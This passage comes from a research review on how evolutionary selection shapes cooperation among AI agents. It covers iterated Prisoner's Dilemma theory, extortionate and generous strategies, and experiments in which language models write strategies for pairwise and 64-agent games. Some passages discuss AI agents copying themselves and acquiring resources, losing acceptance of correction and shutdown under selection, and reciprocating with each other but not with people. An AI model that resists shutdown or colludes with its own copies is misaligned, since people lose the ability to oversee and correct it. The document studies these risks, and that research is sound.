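Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration, which applies the principle to environmental protection, states that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Because the outcomes experts foresee include the collapse of society, Müller and colleagues hold that the only acceptable course is to act on the worst of them. Boudry objects that precaution can also cause harm. He cites opposition to nuclear power, which he says led to tens of thousands of premature deaths from fossil-fuel pollution, and the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine during the COVID pandemic over blood clots that the disease itself caused far more often. He still agrees with them on banning the release of self-replicating agents, although he judges the risk differently.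 Neither argument bears on how likely selection is to produce selfish AIs.

Ramsey and Tao (*Philosophy of Science*, 2026) hold that evolving AI is dangerous for reasons other than selfishness. If they are right, showing that selection need not make AIs selfish would not show that evolving AI is safe. The rabies virus and the self-copying program that uses up shared resources support this view, since neither needs a selfish character in any ordinary sense to do harm.

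### Questions of fact

Part of this dispute is about the meaning of words and how much risk is acceptable, which no experiment will resolve. Other parts depend on facts that researchers can investigate, such as how much copying already happens without a human decision. Rana and Singh propose checking a deployed system for five properties: whether it can create new instances of itself, whether changes persist in those instances, whether it can generate variation, whether anything such as profit or engagement selects among the variants, and whether it can reach outside resources such as cloud servers. A system with all five could become a lineage, even if its abilities are modest.

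Hendrycks and Boudry also disagree about which agents human criteria will favor. Hendrycks expects agents with weak constraints to outperform scrupulous ones, while Boudry expects customers, regulators and developers to remove agents with weak constraints. Researchers could test this by starting several populations from the same mixture of agents, selecting which agents to copy by profit in one, customer ratings in another and an automated benchmark in a third, and comparing each with a neutral control. The result may depend on whether the people doing the selecting also suffer the harm, so an experiment should include victims who have no say in which agents get copied.

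Testing the claim about cognitive capacity requires a different experiment, in which researchers select only for performance over many generations and measure whether the agents still accept correction and shutdown. Müller and colleagues predict that acceptance will decline more than in the neutral control, but Boudry's chess example suggests that it need not. It is also unknown whether evaluators would notice a harmful trait and select against it before it spread through most of the population.

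It is also unclear whether many independent breeders would produce a variety of agents or converge on the same profitable type. Hendrycks expects AIs to reciprocate with one another but not with people, which raises the question of whether agents in any unequal population would cooperate with those who have little to offer in return.

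## The case that repeated interaction favours cooperation

In a donation game between strangers, defectors drive out cooperators because nobody can retaliate later. Persistent agents often meet the same partners again, so an agent that exploits a partner may lose that partner's help for a long time. This makes direct reciprocity possible. Game theorists have worked out when agents that practise it can keep defectors out, and have also found strategies that use repetition to extort their partners.

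### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments of the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the same two players face a social dilemma repeatedly. He invited researchers to submit programs, and later also readers of computer magazines. Each player scores 3 in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0. Every program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and the highest average score won. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, cooperates in the first round and then repeats its partner's previous move. It won both the first tournament, which had 14 entries, and the second, which had 63.

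Tit-for-tat never outscores its partner in a match, because it defects only after the partner has done so. It won because both sides scored well in many of its matches. Axelrod credited its success to five properties: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates, it forgives, it does not try to outdo its partner, and others can easily understand it.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues got the surviving code of the 63 programs running again for *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025). They repeated the tournament 25,000 times because some programs make random choices. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the repetitions and a little-known program by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so Axelrod's single run could easily have had a different winner. Borufsen's program resembles tit-for-tat, but it can end cycles of retaliation and stops cooperating with partners that seem random or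 hostile.

The field also suited tit-for-tat unusually well. The programs cooperated 75% of the time on average, and many entrants knew the result of the first tournament and had designed programs that would cooperate with tit-for-tat. When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer strategies, the best of the original entries, Borufsen's program, came 16th. Researchers had trained eleven of the top 16 by automated optimisation. The leaders cooperated with one another but seemed to exploit weaker opponents. In a tournament those opponents stay in the field, whereas under selection they would become rarer and the gain from exploiting them would shrink. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all kinds of field.

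### When tit-for-tat resists defectors

A tournament ranks programs without copying any of them, so it cannot show what selection would do. Showing that requires comparing what each strategy earns as its share of the population changes. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* sets out the standard model, in which two agents play the donation game, with benefit *b* and cost *c*, and after each round play another round with probability *w*. They play 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average, or 10 if *w* = 0.9. The total payoffs are as follows, with the values for *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *w* = 0.9 in brackets.

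| Strategy | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) [20] | −*c* [−1] |
| Always-defect | *b* [3] | 0 [0] |

If almost everyone plays tit-for-tat, a rare defector gets *b* from each partner in the first round and nothing afterwards. It does worse than the others if

(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*, which simplifies to *w* > *c*/*b*.

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, tit-for-tat resists always-defect whenever the chance of another round exceeds one in three. With Axelrod's payoffs, the threshold is one in two. Axelrod meant each match in his second tournament to continue with probability 0.9965 after every move, far above that threshold.

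It is harder for tit-for-tat to spread among defectors. A lone tit-for-tat agent loses 1 to every partner and gains nothing, so it needs others of its kind. If a share *x* of a large population plays tit-for-tat and partners meet at random, tit-for-tat earns *x*(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) − (1 − *x*)*c* on average and always-defect earns *xb*. Tit-for-tat does better if

*x* > *c*(1 − *w*)/(*w*(*b* − *c*)).

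| Chance of another round | Average number of rounds | Share of tit-for-tat needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.7 | 75% |
| 0.50 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.70 | 3.3 | 21% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 5.6% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.5% |

Long relationships make it much easier for reciprocity to start, but they do not guarantee it. When *w* exceeds *c*/*b*, a population of defectors and a population of reciprocators can each persist, and which strategy selection favours depends on the starting mixture.

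In a population of AI agents, *w* depends partly on how operators copy and remove agents. Suppose two agents would meet again with probability 0.9, but operators replace 10% of the agents between meetings with newcomers that inherit no history. Both partners survive with probability 0.81, so *w* falls to 0.73, and the share of tit-for-tat needed rises from 5.6% to about 19%. Frequent selection can thus weaken the reciprocity that would otherwise keep defectors out. Agents that know when they will be shut down can also defect in the last round without being punished. Axelrod varied the length of matches in his second tournament to prevent this. An agent can also defect on one partner after another unless its reputation follows it.

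The condition also clarifies Hendrycks's argument that capable AIs would have little reason to cooperate with people. If the partners are unequal, each agent's reason to cooperate depends on the benefit it receives from the other. An agent that gives up 1 unit to help a weak partner and gets back help worth 1.05 units has a reason to keep cooperating only if the chance of another round exceeds about 95%. If the partner's help is worth less than 1 unit, the agent has no reason to cooperate, however likely another round is.

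### Extortionate strategies

Tit-for-tat treats both sides alike, and for decades researchers generally assumed that no simple strategy could force a partner to accept an unfair share in a repeated game. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved them wrong. They studied strategies that remember only the previous round, each of which consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each combination of the two players' last moves. Some of these strategies enforce a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the partner does. They call them zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the proof. The extortionate ones enforce

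*s*ₓ − *P* = χ(*s*ᵧ − *P*),

where *s*ₓ is the extortioner's average score per round, *s*ᵧ is the partner's, *P* is the payoff for mutual defection, and χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1.

With Axelrod's payoffs and χ = 3, an extortioner can base each move on the imbalance from the previous round, which is its own payoff minus 1, less three times the partner's payoff minus 1. The imbalance is −4 if both cooperated, −13 if only the partner defected, +7 if only the extortioner defected, and 0 if both defected. The extortioner cooperates with probability 1 + imbalance/26 if it cooperated in the previous round, and with probability imbalance/26 if it defected. For the four outcomes in the order above, these probabilities are 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0.

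*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a short proof that such a rule works. Over a long match, the number of times a player switches from cooperation to defection differs by at most one from the number of times it switches back. The extortioner's adjustments must therefore average zero, and because each adjustment is 1/26 of the imbalance, the imbalance also averages zero. The extortioner's gain above 1 is then exactly three times its partner's.

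The partner can still affect the two players' combined score. If it always defects, both players score 1. If it always cooperates, the extortioner defects in 4 rounds out of 11, so the partner scores 21/11, or about 1.91, and the extortioner 41/11, or about 3.73. Two cooperators would have scored 3 each. But the partner can't score more than 1.91 against this extortioner, however many rounds it remembers.

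Press and Dyson also simulated an extortioner with χ = 5 playing against a partner that changes its strategy in small steps, each of which raises its own score. In every run they tried, the partner ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 while the extortioner scored 3.94. A partner that understands the situation may refuse to cooperate, which lowers both scores, in the hope that the extortioner will reduce its demand, but this is futile if the extortioner never changes its strategy. The simulation involves learning but not selection, since no one copies or removes either player. An AI agent that rewrites its instructions to raise its income could learn to give in to extortion in the same way, even though selection might never have produced the extortioner.

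### Why extortion seldom lasts in one large population

A strategy that spreads meets its own copies more often, and extortioners do badly against each other. An extortioner with χ = 3 forces its own gain above *P* to be three times its opponent's. When two of them meet, each gain must be three times the other, which is possible only if both are zero. Each therefore scores *P*, which is only 1 in Axelrod's game.

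Suppose extortioners with χ = 3 enter a large population of unconditional cooperators. At first the extortioners earn 3.73 and the cooperators earn 3. As extortioners spread, they meet each other more often and earn only 1 when they do, while cooperators still earn 1.91 against an extortioner. The two strategies earn the same once extortioners make up four-ninths of the population, at which point the average score has fallen from 3 to about 2.5. This loss lasts only because nobody retaliates and no other strategy arises. Hilbe and colleagues found that other strategies, including always-defect, can invade such a mixture.

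Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, tested a related strategy that fixes its partner's score at 2. They matched it against win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats its last move after scoring 3 or 5 and changes it after scoring 0 or 1. The controlling strategy won every match, by about 2.45 to 2. But it scores only 2 against itself, while win-stay-lose-shift scores 3 against itself. Win-stay-lose-shift drove the controlling strategy to extinction even when the latter started with 90% of the population. Ranking the agents by how often they beat their opponents would therefore have picked the wrong strategy. Simulations with 1,024 agents gave similar results.

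Extortioners can help cooperation get started. An extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection, so in a long match against a constant defector it earns the same as the defector, and its share of the population can grow by chance. Once defectors are rare, win-stay-lose-shift can take over. In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, a population with only always-defect and win-stay-lose-shift could get stuck in defection for a long time, and adding either extortioners or tit-for-tat helped it escape. They compare extortioners to a catalyst because extortion was never the most common strategy in the long run.

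Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, identified the strategies in the same mathematical family that do succeed, which they call generous. A generous agent cooperates fully with a partner that cooperates. If the partner defects, both end up with less than they would earn by mutual cooperation, and the generous agent accepts the larger loss. Let *g*, between 0 and 1, be the partner's loss divided by the generous agent's loss. When payoffs have only a small effect on copying, the strategy is robust in a population of *N* agents if

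*g* ≥ (*N* + 1)/(2*N* − 1).

A strategy is robust here if no other strategy, however long its memory, is more likely to replace it than a neutral variant would be. For 100 agents, this requires *g* to be at least 0.51, so a generous agent can lose up to almost twice as much as the defector.

A generous agent earns less than a defector in every match between them, but defectors gain little in a population of generous agents. In the donation game with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, an agent with *g* = 0.6 cooperates with a constant defector in 22% of rounds. It loses 0.22 per round and the defector gains 0.67. Two generous agents gain 2 each per round, so a rare defector earns a third of what the others earn.

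In Stewart and Plotkin's simulations, populations of 100 agents that started with extortionate strategies evolved generous ones. When mutants could use any strategy with a one-round memory, larger populations spent over 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as they would have by chance. Since those strategies are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, this is strong evidence that selection favours them, but it does not mean that populations spent most of their time there.

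### Where extortion can persist

In very small populations, an agent can get ahead by holding others back. If only two agents exist, the one that wins their match is more likely to be copied, and it never meets its own copy. Hilbe and colleagues give a condition for win-stay-lose-shift to outperform extortioners in a donation game where mutual defection pays 0. In a population of *M* agents, a lone win-stay-lose-shift agent that earns *a* from each extortioner earns (*M* − 1)*a* in total. Each extortioner earns χ*a* from that agent and nothing from the other extortioners, because they defect against each other. The lone agent is ahead if *M* is greater than 1 + χ, which means more than 4 agents when χ = 3 and more than 21 when χ = 20. When mutants could use any strategy with a one-round memory, selection stopped favouring extortion once the population exceeded about 10 agents. Many AI systems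 run in teams that small, and if operators choose agents by comparing them only within a team, they may select for extortion even when the whole population is large.

Extortion can also persist in large populations when members of one population play only against members of another, as buyers and sellers do. Extortioners then never meet each other, and their partners do best by cooperating fully. But once their partners cooperate unconditionally, the extortioners could earn more by always defecting, and if they switch, their partners have no reason to keep cooperating. Extortion therefore lasts only if the extorting population changes slowly enough not to make that switch. In a model of hosts and the microbes living in them, Hilbe and colleagues found that neither side extorted the other when both evolved at similar speeds. When the microbes evolved faster, they gained at first, but the hosts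 eventually evolved extortion and took more than 90% of the surplus on average. Biologists call this advantage of the slower side the Red King effect. If the effect carries over to AI agents, a few rarely updated selling agents could come to extort a large population of buying agents whose owners revise them every day.

Agents that recognise their own kind can avoid the low payoffs they would get from extorting each other. Adami and Hintze considered agents that carry a tag, cooperate with others that have it, and use the controlling strategy on everyone else. Constant defectors beat the controlling strategy when it has no tags, but tagged agents spread against them once the tagged agents exceed 20% of the population. Adami and Hintze expect this advantage to be short-lived, because other agents will evolve to imitate the tag or otherwise defeat recognition. How long it would last among AI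 agents may depend on how easily they can forge the tag, which copies of one program could make harder by using a secret key.

### Errors and forgiveness

The calculations for tit-for-tat assume that every agent does what it intends and sees correctly what its partner did. If one of two tit-for-tat agents defects by mistake, its partner retaliates in the next round, the first agent retaliates for that, and they take turns defecting until another mistake interrupts the pattern. In an endless match with occasional mistakes, they cooperate only half the time, so with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 each earns an average of 1 per round instead of 2. These averages are the same however rare the mistakes are, because the effect of each mistake lasts until the next. Long relationships make reciprocity more profitable, but they also leave more time for this alternating retaliation.

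Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament with a 1% chance that each move would be reversed, or about three errors in an average match. Cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and tit-for-tat no longer came first. The new winner cooperated 61% of the time, less than the average program and less than tit-for-tat, which cooperated 70% of the time. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the test is a little unfair, because Axelrod's contestants would probably have written more forgiving programs if they had expected errors.

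Generous tit-for-tat ends feuds by sometimes cooperating after a defection. It can't do this too often, because a constant defector receives *b* whenever it does. If it cooperates after a defection with probability *q*, the defector earns *qb* per round on average. This is less than the reward for mutual cooperation, *b* − *c*, only if *q* is below 1 − *c*/*b*, which is two-thirds in the example.

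Win-stay-lose-shift repairs mistakes in another way. After one agent defects by accident, both defect in the next round and both return to cooperation in the round after that. But the strategy cooperates with a constant defector every second round, so it keeps defectors out only if *b* is more than twice *c*. It also exploits partners that never retaliate, because after defecting against one by accident, it goes on defecting until another mistake occurs. This puts unconditional cooperators at a disadvantage and so keeps the population from becoming too lenient.

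### Drift and cycles

Leniency is a problem because unconditional cooperators earn exactly as much as everyone else in a population of tit-for-tat agents that make no mistakes, so selection does not stop them from spreading by chance. With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *w* = 0.9, a rare defector gets 3 from each tit-for-tat agent but 30 from each unconditional cooperator, while the residents get 20 from each other. Defectors start to spread once unconditional cooperators exceed 63% of the population. The unconditional cooperators then dwindle because they lose 10 to every defector they meet, while tit-for-tat agents lose only 1. If enough tit-for-tat agents remain, they can recover. Otherwise defection takes over until a cluster of reciprocators happens to arise. *Landscape and flux for quantifying global stability and dynamics of game theory* describes how models that include mutation can cycle indefinitely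 between always-defect, always-cooperate and tit-for-tat.

Replacing tit-for-tat with a better strategy does not fully solve the problem. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* reports a stable cooperative mixture of strategies, but attributes the stability partly to the limited set of strategies in the model. If any strategy can arise, all are vulnerable to indirect invasion. This happens when a harmless variant spreads by chance and makes it possible for a third strategy to invade. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) reports that indirect invasions account for more than 80% of the transitions in simulated populations above 500 agents. A test that adds one exploiter at a time to a cooperative population would miss these invasions.

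A cooperative population can nevertheless last a very long time without being strictly stable. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated populations in which the cost of cooperating is close to the benefit it gives, for instance 95% of it. With 1,000 agents, strong selection and a mutation rate between 0.5% and 5% (the share of agents adopting a random new strategy in each generation), the population cooperated nearly all the time. Below 0.01%, the population spent more time in defection because reciprocators took longer to appear. Above 5%, random change overwhelmed selection. Cooperation usually ended when reciprocators drifted into leniency, and in large populations mutation slowed this drift by maintaining a varied mix of strategies. In populations of 100, more mutation shortened the cooperative periods. Under the best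 conditions, large populations sustained high cooperation even when its cost was 99.7% of the benefit.

This strongly supports the optimistic view, but it depends on conditions that agent populations may not meet. Nowak mostly studied endless games, which remove the difficulty of short relationships, and the most extreme strategies made a mistake in only one move in 10,000. New strategies also tended to have very high or very low probabilities of cooperating, and the process worked much less well without this bias. A language model that rewrites its own prompts may produce a narrower range of variants. Most current experiments are closer in size to the population of 100 agents than to the population of 1,000. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, also found that evolution can settle on either cooperation or defection, depending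 on the mutation rate, how quickly the population replaces its members, and how much they remember.

### When the stakes evolve

All these results assume fixed payoffs, but agents that trust each other may start to exchange larger favours. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, let the benefit *B* and cost *C* of cooperation evolve along with the strategies. They assumed that more valuable favours also cost more, with *B* = γ*C* + *k*. Their populations of 100 agents started with *B* = 3 and *C* = 1 and soon cooperated. With γ = 1.25, *B* and *C* then rose, cooperation collapsed, and most populations ended up defecting.

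Larger favours spread at first because they bring higher payoffs among cooperators. When the cost rises from 1 to 10, the benefit rises from 3 to 14.25, so the net reward for mutual cooperation grows from 2 to 4.25. But the benefit falls from 3 times the cost to 1.4 times, and fewer cooperative strategies can keep defectors out at that ratio. By Stewart and Plotkin's formulas, the share of robust strategies falls from 71% to 18% among those that cooperate with their own kind, and rises from 13% to 32% among those that defect against their own kind. In many runs the average payoff fell even though the reward for mutual cooperation was higher than ever.

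The collapse depends on how costs and benefits change together. Cooperation remained stable when benefits could grow without higher costs. It became more common when costs rose faster than benefits, because selection then favoured smaller acts of help, which made defection less tempting but also reduced the reward for cooperating. In another version, agents could recover part of the benefit they lost when a partner defected. After cooperation collapsed, those populations came to consist mostly of agents that alternated between cooperation and defection.

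A large and varied population might escape the collapse. With γ = 1.25, the cost cannot exceed 80% of the benefit if it starts from these values, and Nowak's populations of 1,000 kept cooperating at much higher ratios. But Nowak held the payoffs fixed, and Stewart and Plotkin used populations of 100 in which new variants were rare. Neither set of simulations shows what would happen if stakes evolved in a large population with frequent mutation.

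## Evidence from evolving language-model strategies in pairs and large groups

Direct reciprocity works in pairs because an agent that withholds help hurts only the partner who defected. When 64 agents share a computing budget and none can see who overused it, an agent that retaliates hurts everyone. Since 2025, researchers have had language models write strategies for both situations, then put the strategies under selection. Aggressive strategies usually became less common in pairs, but selfish ones took over in groups of 64.

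### From a written strategy to a population

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, introduced the method that most of these experiments share. A language model reads the rules of the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and an instruction to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral, which the researchers call its attitude. It describes a strategy in prose, and a model then turns the prose into a short program that chooses each move from the history of the match. Willis and colleagues used programs because language models that pick moves one at a time often miss simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their last move. People can also read and test a program before using it.

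GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 25 strategies per attitude under each of three prompts. The Default prompt described the game directly, and the Refine prompt also asked the model to criticise and rewrite its strategy. The Prose prompt disguised the game as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation.

The population has 12 agents, each with one attitude. For every match, an agent draws a random program from the set for its attitude. All agents play each other for 1,000 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs, and their total payoffs serve as fitness in one step of a Moran process. The run ends when all 12 agents have the same attitude. Copies inherit the attitude but not a particular program, so selection can make aggression more common but cannot favor the most effective aggressive program.

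The results need to be compared with the starting mix. If attitude made no difference to payoffs, each attitude would take over in a share of runs equal to its share of the starting population. Aggressive agents that start as 8 of 12 would therefore take over in 67% of runs by chance, so a takeover rate of 77% from that start is a gain for aggression, but 60% is not.

### Results in pairs

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using 500 runs per condition instead of 100. This reduced the sampling error from about 5 percentage points to 2. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) then tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1, each from a different Chinese laboratory. The table gives the percentage of runs in which aggressive agents took over, averaged over models and prompts. In the noisy games,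 each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

| Aggressive share at start | Noise | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Four later Western models | Four Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | none | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| 33% | 10% | 23% | 29% | 35% |
| 67% | none | 46% | 42% | 42% |
| 67% | 10% | 57% | 65% | 68% |

Without noise, aggressive strategies did badly. When strategies started in equal numbers, aggressive ones took over in at most 27% of runs for any combination of model and prompt. When aggressive strategies started as the majority, they took over in more than 67% of runs for only one of the 30 combinations, and that result, 70%, is within sampling error of 67%.

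The payoffs for GPT-4o's Default strategies show why. An aggressive agent averaged 2.09 per round against a cooperative one, which earned 1.55. But two cooperative agents playing each other earned 3.00 each, while two aggressive agents earned 1.81 each. In a population with four agents of each attitude, these scores give a cooperative agent a total 19% higher than an aggressive agent's. With eight aggressive agents, cooperative agents seldom meet one another, and all three attitudes earn almost exactly the same. Aggression took over in 66% of runs from that start, about the rate expected by chance.

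Aggressive programs differed widely between models. Under the Default prompt, Qwen3-Max's never cooperated. They earned less than half as much as its cooperative programs and took over in 1% of runs from an equal start. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive programs cooperated with each other 41% of the time and took over in 14% of runs. Aggressive programs did better under the Refine prompt, partly because they were less hostile. Claude Sonnet 4.6's earned 1.00 per round against each other under Default, the payoff for constant mutual defection, but 2.43 under Refine. Their takeover rate from an equal start rose from 2% to 23%. In these noiseless games, the programs that exploited others most openly were the least likely to take over.

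Cooperative and neutral programs behaved much alike in the original experiment. Both usually opened with cooperation and then roughly followed tit-for-tat, so it matters little which won more often. Differences between companies are also hard to interpret in the study of later Western models, because each company's own model turned its strategies into code, and a model that coded poorly could make a sound strategy fail. In the study of Chinese models, GPT-5.4 Mini coded all the strategies. When Zúñiga Bolívar had DeepSeek V4 recode about a tenth of the programs, aggressive takeover rates moved by at most 4 points, though recoding all of them might have moved the rates further.

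### What noise changes

Noise removed most of aggression's disadvantage. When aggressive agents started in the majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash's took over in 77% of runs under one prompt and 73% under another, both clearly above their starting share. Six of the 12 combinations for the Chinese models also exceeded that share, at 72% to 80%. Others stayed below it, including GPT-5.4 Mini under the Default prompt, at 52%. Averaged over models, aggressive agents took over about as often as their starting share in this condition, so aggression showed no general tendency to spread.

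Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides aggression. In a game without errors, a partner that suddenly defects must be trying to exploit the other player, but in a noisy game the defection may be an accident, so there is less reason to retaliate. Cooperators also seem to have retaliated too much. With 10% noise, two agents that always tried to cooperate would still average 2.89 per round, and two tit-for-tat players would average 2.25. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative agents averaged only 2.07 with each other under the Default prompt, down from 2.99 without noise, so most of the loss came from their responses to errors. Under the Prose prompt, the average for the same model's cooperative agents fell only from 2.64 to 2.51, which suggests that the harm depends heavily on how forgiving the strategies are.

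The noise in these experiments is also high. An agent makes about 100 unintended moves in a match of 1,000 rounds, ten times the error rate that Knight and colleagues used in their rerun of Axelrod's tournament. Agents that rarely misread each other may fare more like agents in the noiseless games.

### Models that choose each move

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) asked models to choose every move instead of writing a program to play. Their main tournaments began with two copies each of an OpenAI model, a Google model and ten standard strategies, including tit-for-tat. The models knew the chance that a match would end after each round. Over five phases, each type's number of copies changed in proportion to the square of its score relative to the average.

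When the game had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2% of its moves and grew from 2 copies to 16, while GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% and had died out by the third phase. When the chance of ending was 10%, GPT-4o mini grew from 2 copies to 3 and Gemini stayed at 2. These results fit the theory of reciprocity, in which cooperation requires at least an even chance of another round for these payoffs. Selection only changed how many copies of each model were playing and did not create either model's behaviour.

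Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so a change from 2 copies to 3 is weak evidence. In the tournament with the newer models and a 25% chance that a match ended after each round, no type gained or lost a copy, which they call a stable equilibrium. Rounding may explain much of this stability, because a type with two copies needed a score about 12% above the average to earn a third.

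### Anonymous groups of 4 and 64

In a later study, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) turned to groups whose members cannot identify one another. Their motivating example is AI assistants that share an online service with limited capacity. Each assistant serves its user best by sending many requests, but if too many assistants do so, the service slows down for everyone.

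Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies under two attitudes. The Collective instructions used words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", and the Selfish ones used words such as "opportunistic" and "self-interested". Each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each of three games:

- In the public goods game, each agent keeps 1 unit or contributes it. The group doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all members.
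- In the collective risk game, each agent again keeps or contributes 1 unit, and everyone receives 2 if at least half of the group contributes.
- In the common resource game, agents harvest a stock that regrows if they hold back. If everyone takes the larger amount at once, the stock disappears for good.

The simulated population has 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. Their agents play in random groups for 20 rounds and see only how many others cooperated in the previous round. After four games, each user may copy a random peer's model and attitude through payoff-biased imitation. Mutation occasionally changes the model or the attitude. Willis and colleagues ran each condition 100 times for 2,000 generations and averaged the results over the last 100 generations.

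| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare runs from 0% for the lowest total payoff a group could earn to 100% for the highest. In the public goods game, welfare equals the share of moves that were contributions, so agents in groups of 64 contributed only 4% of the time. The 23% for collective risk is no better than the 24% a group of 64 would score if nobody ever contributed. That score is above 0% because the worst possible result is for 31 agents to contribute and miss the threshold by one.

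Mutation favours neither attitude, so without selection half of the users would be Collective on average. Selection therefore worked against the Collective attitude in every game with groups of 64, and in two of the three games with groups of 4. The exception was the common resource game, where selection mainly favoured one model, Gemini. Gemini users made up 84% of that population and were split almost evenly between Collective and Selfish.

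Attitude also doesn't reliably predict exploitation. When Willis and colleagues made selection four times as strong, Selfish Gemini users grew to 87% of the population in the common resource game with groups of 4, yet welfare was 94%. Gemini's Selfish programs mostly held back in small groups, so their spread did little harm. In groups of 64, Selfish GPT-5.4 Mini users made up 65% of the public goods population under the original settings. When such agents play only one another, they contribute almost nothing.

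Stronger selection made the large groups worse, cutting the Collective share to between 3% and 6%. Selection a quarter as strong as in the main experiment left the share at 23% to 36%. The Collective attitude therefore becomes rarer when users imitate high earners more eagerly.

### Why group size matters

In the public goods game, the temptation to defect grows with group size. If *m* of *n* agents contribute, everyone receives 2*m*/*n*, and those who did not contribute also keep their 1 unit. When all contribute, each earns 2. A lone defector earns 2 × 3/4 + 1 = 2.5 in a group of 4 and 2 × 63/64 + 1, or about 2.97, in a group of 64. The gain from defecting rises from 0.5 to about 0.97 because a contributor gets back 1/2 of its own contribution in the group of 4 but only 1/32 in the group of 64.

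Retaliation also weakens as groups grow. An agent that stops contributing lowers the payoff of defectors and innocent members alike, by 0.5 each per round in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64.

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to differences between groups. By chance, some small groups consist entirely of Collective agents, and these may earn enough to make up for what such agents lose in mixed groups. Suppose that reciprocators contribute in the first round and continue only as long as everyone else does, while all other agents always defect. Four reciprocators together earn 2 each in all 20 rounds. In a mixed group, reciprocators lose a little in the first round and then stop contributing. If reciprocators make up a share *x* of a large population, a reciprocator's average total exceeds a defector's by

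19*x*³ − 0.5 in groups of 4, and 19*x*⁶³ − 0.97 in groups of 64.

Reciprocators do better than defectors once they exceed 30% of the population in groups of 4, but in groups of 64 they must exceed 95%. When half of the population are reciprocators, the chance that all the other members of a reciprocator's group are also reciprocators is 1 in 8 in groups of 4 and practically zero in groups of 64.

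This works only because reciprocators stop contributing in bad groups. Agents that contributed in every round would earn 0.5 less per round than defectors in groups of 4, however much the groups varied. The advantage appears in the average payoff, so it doesn't depend on a few lucky users whom others then imitate. Consistent with this, no Collective share changed by more than 2 points when Willis and colleagues reduced the effect of luck by raising the number of games per generation from 4 to 16.

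More tolerant reciprocators could survive among some defectors, but they would not punish free-riders until defection exceeded their tolerance. Most of the Collective programs by Claude and GPT-5.4 Mini were tolerant in this way. In tests that mixed one model's Collective and Selfish programs, cooperation in the public goods game held up until the Collective share fell to around 40% and then collapsed. Such programs protect a group against a few defectors, but each user still has a reason to defect.

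Outcomes in the collective risk game were poor even in small groups. A contribution in this game makes a difference only if the group is exactly one short of the threshold. If each of the other agents contributes half the time, this happens 38% of the time in a group of 4 and 10% of the time in a group of 64. The Collective programs also tended to contribute when enough others were already doing so, and a Selfish agent in such a group could keep its unit without putting the group at risk of missing the threshold.

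Group size has a similar effect in simulations without language models. Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026), in *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*, simulated hand-written strategies in random groups, starting from a population of defectors. In one setting, where a project yields most of its benefit once contributions pass half of the maximum, conditional cooperators reached 96% of the population in groups of 4. In groups of 16, overall cooperation was 5%, even though the total gain from full cooperation grew with group size.

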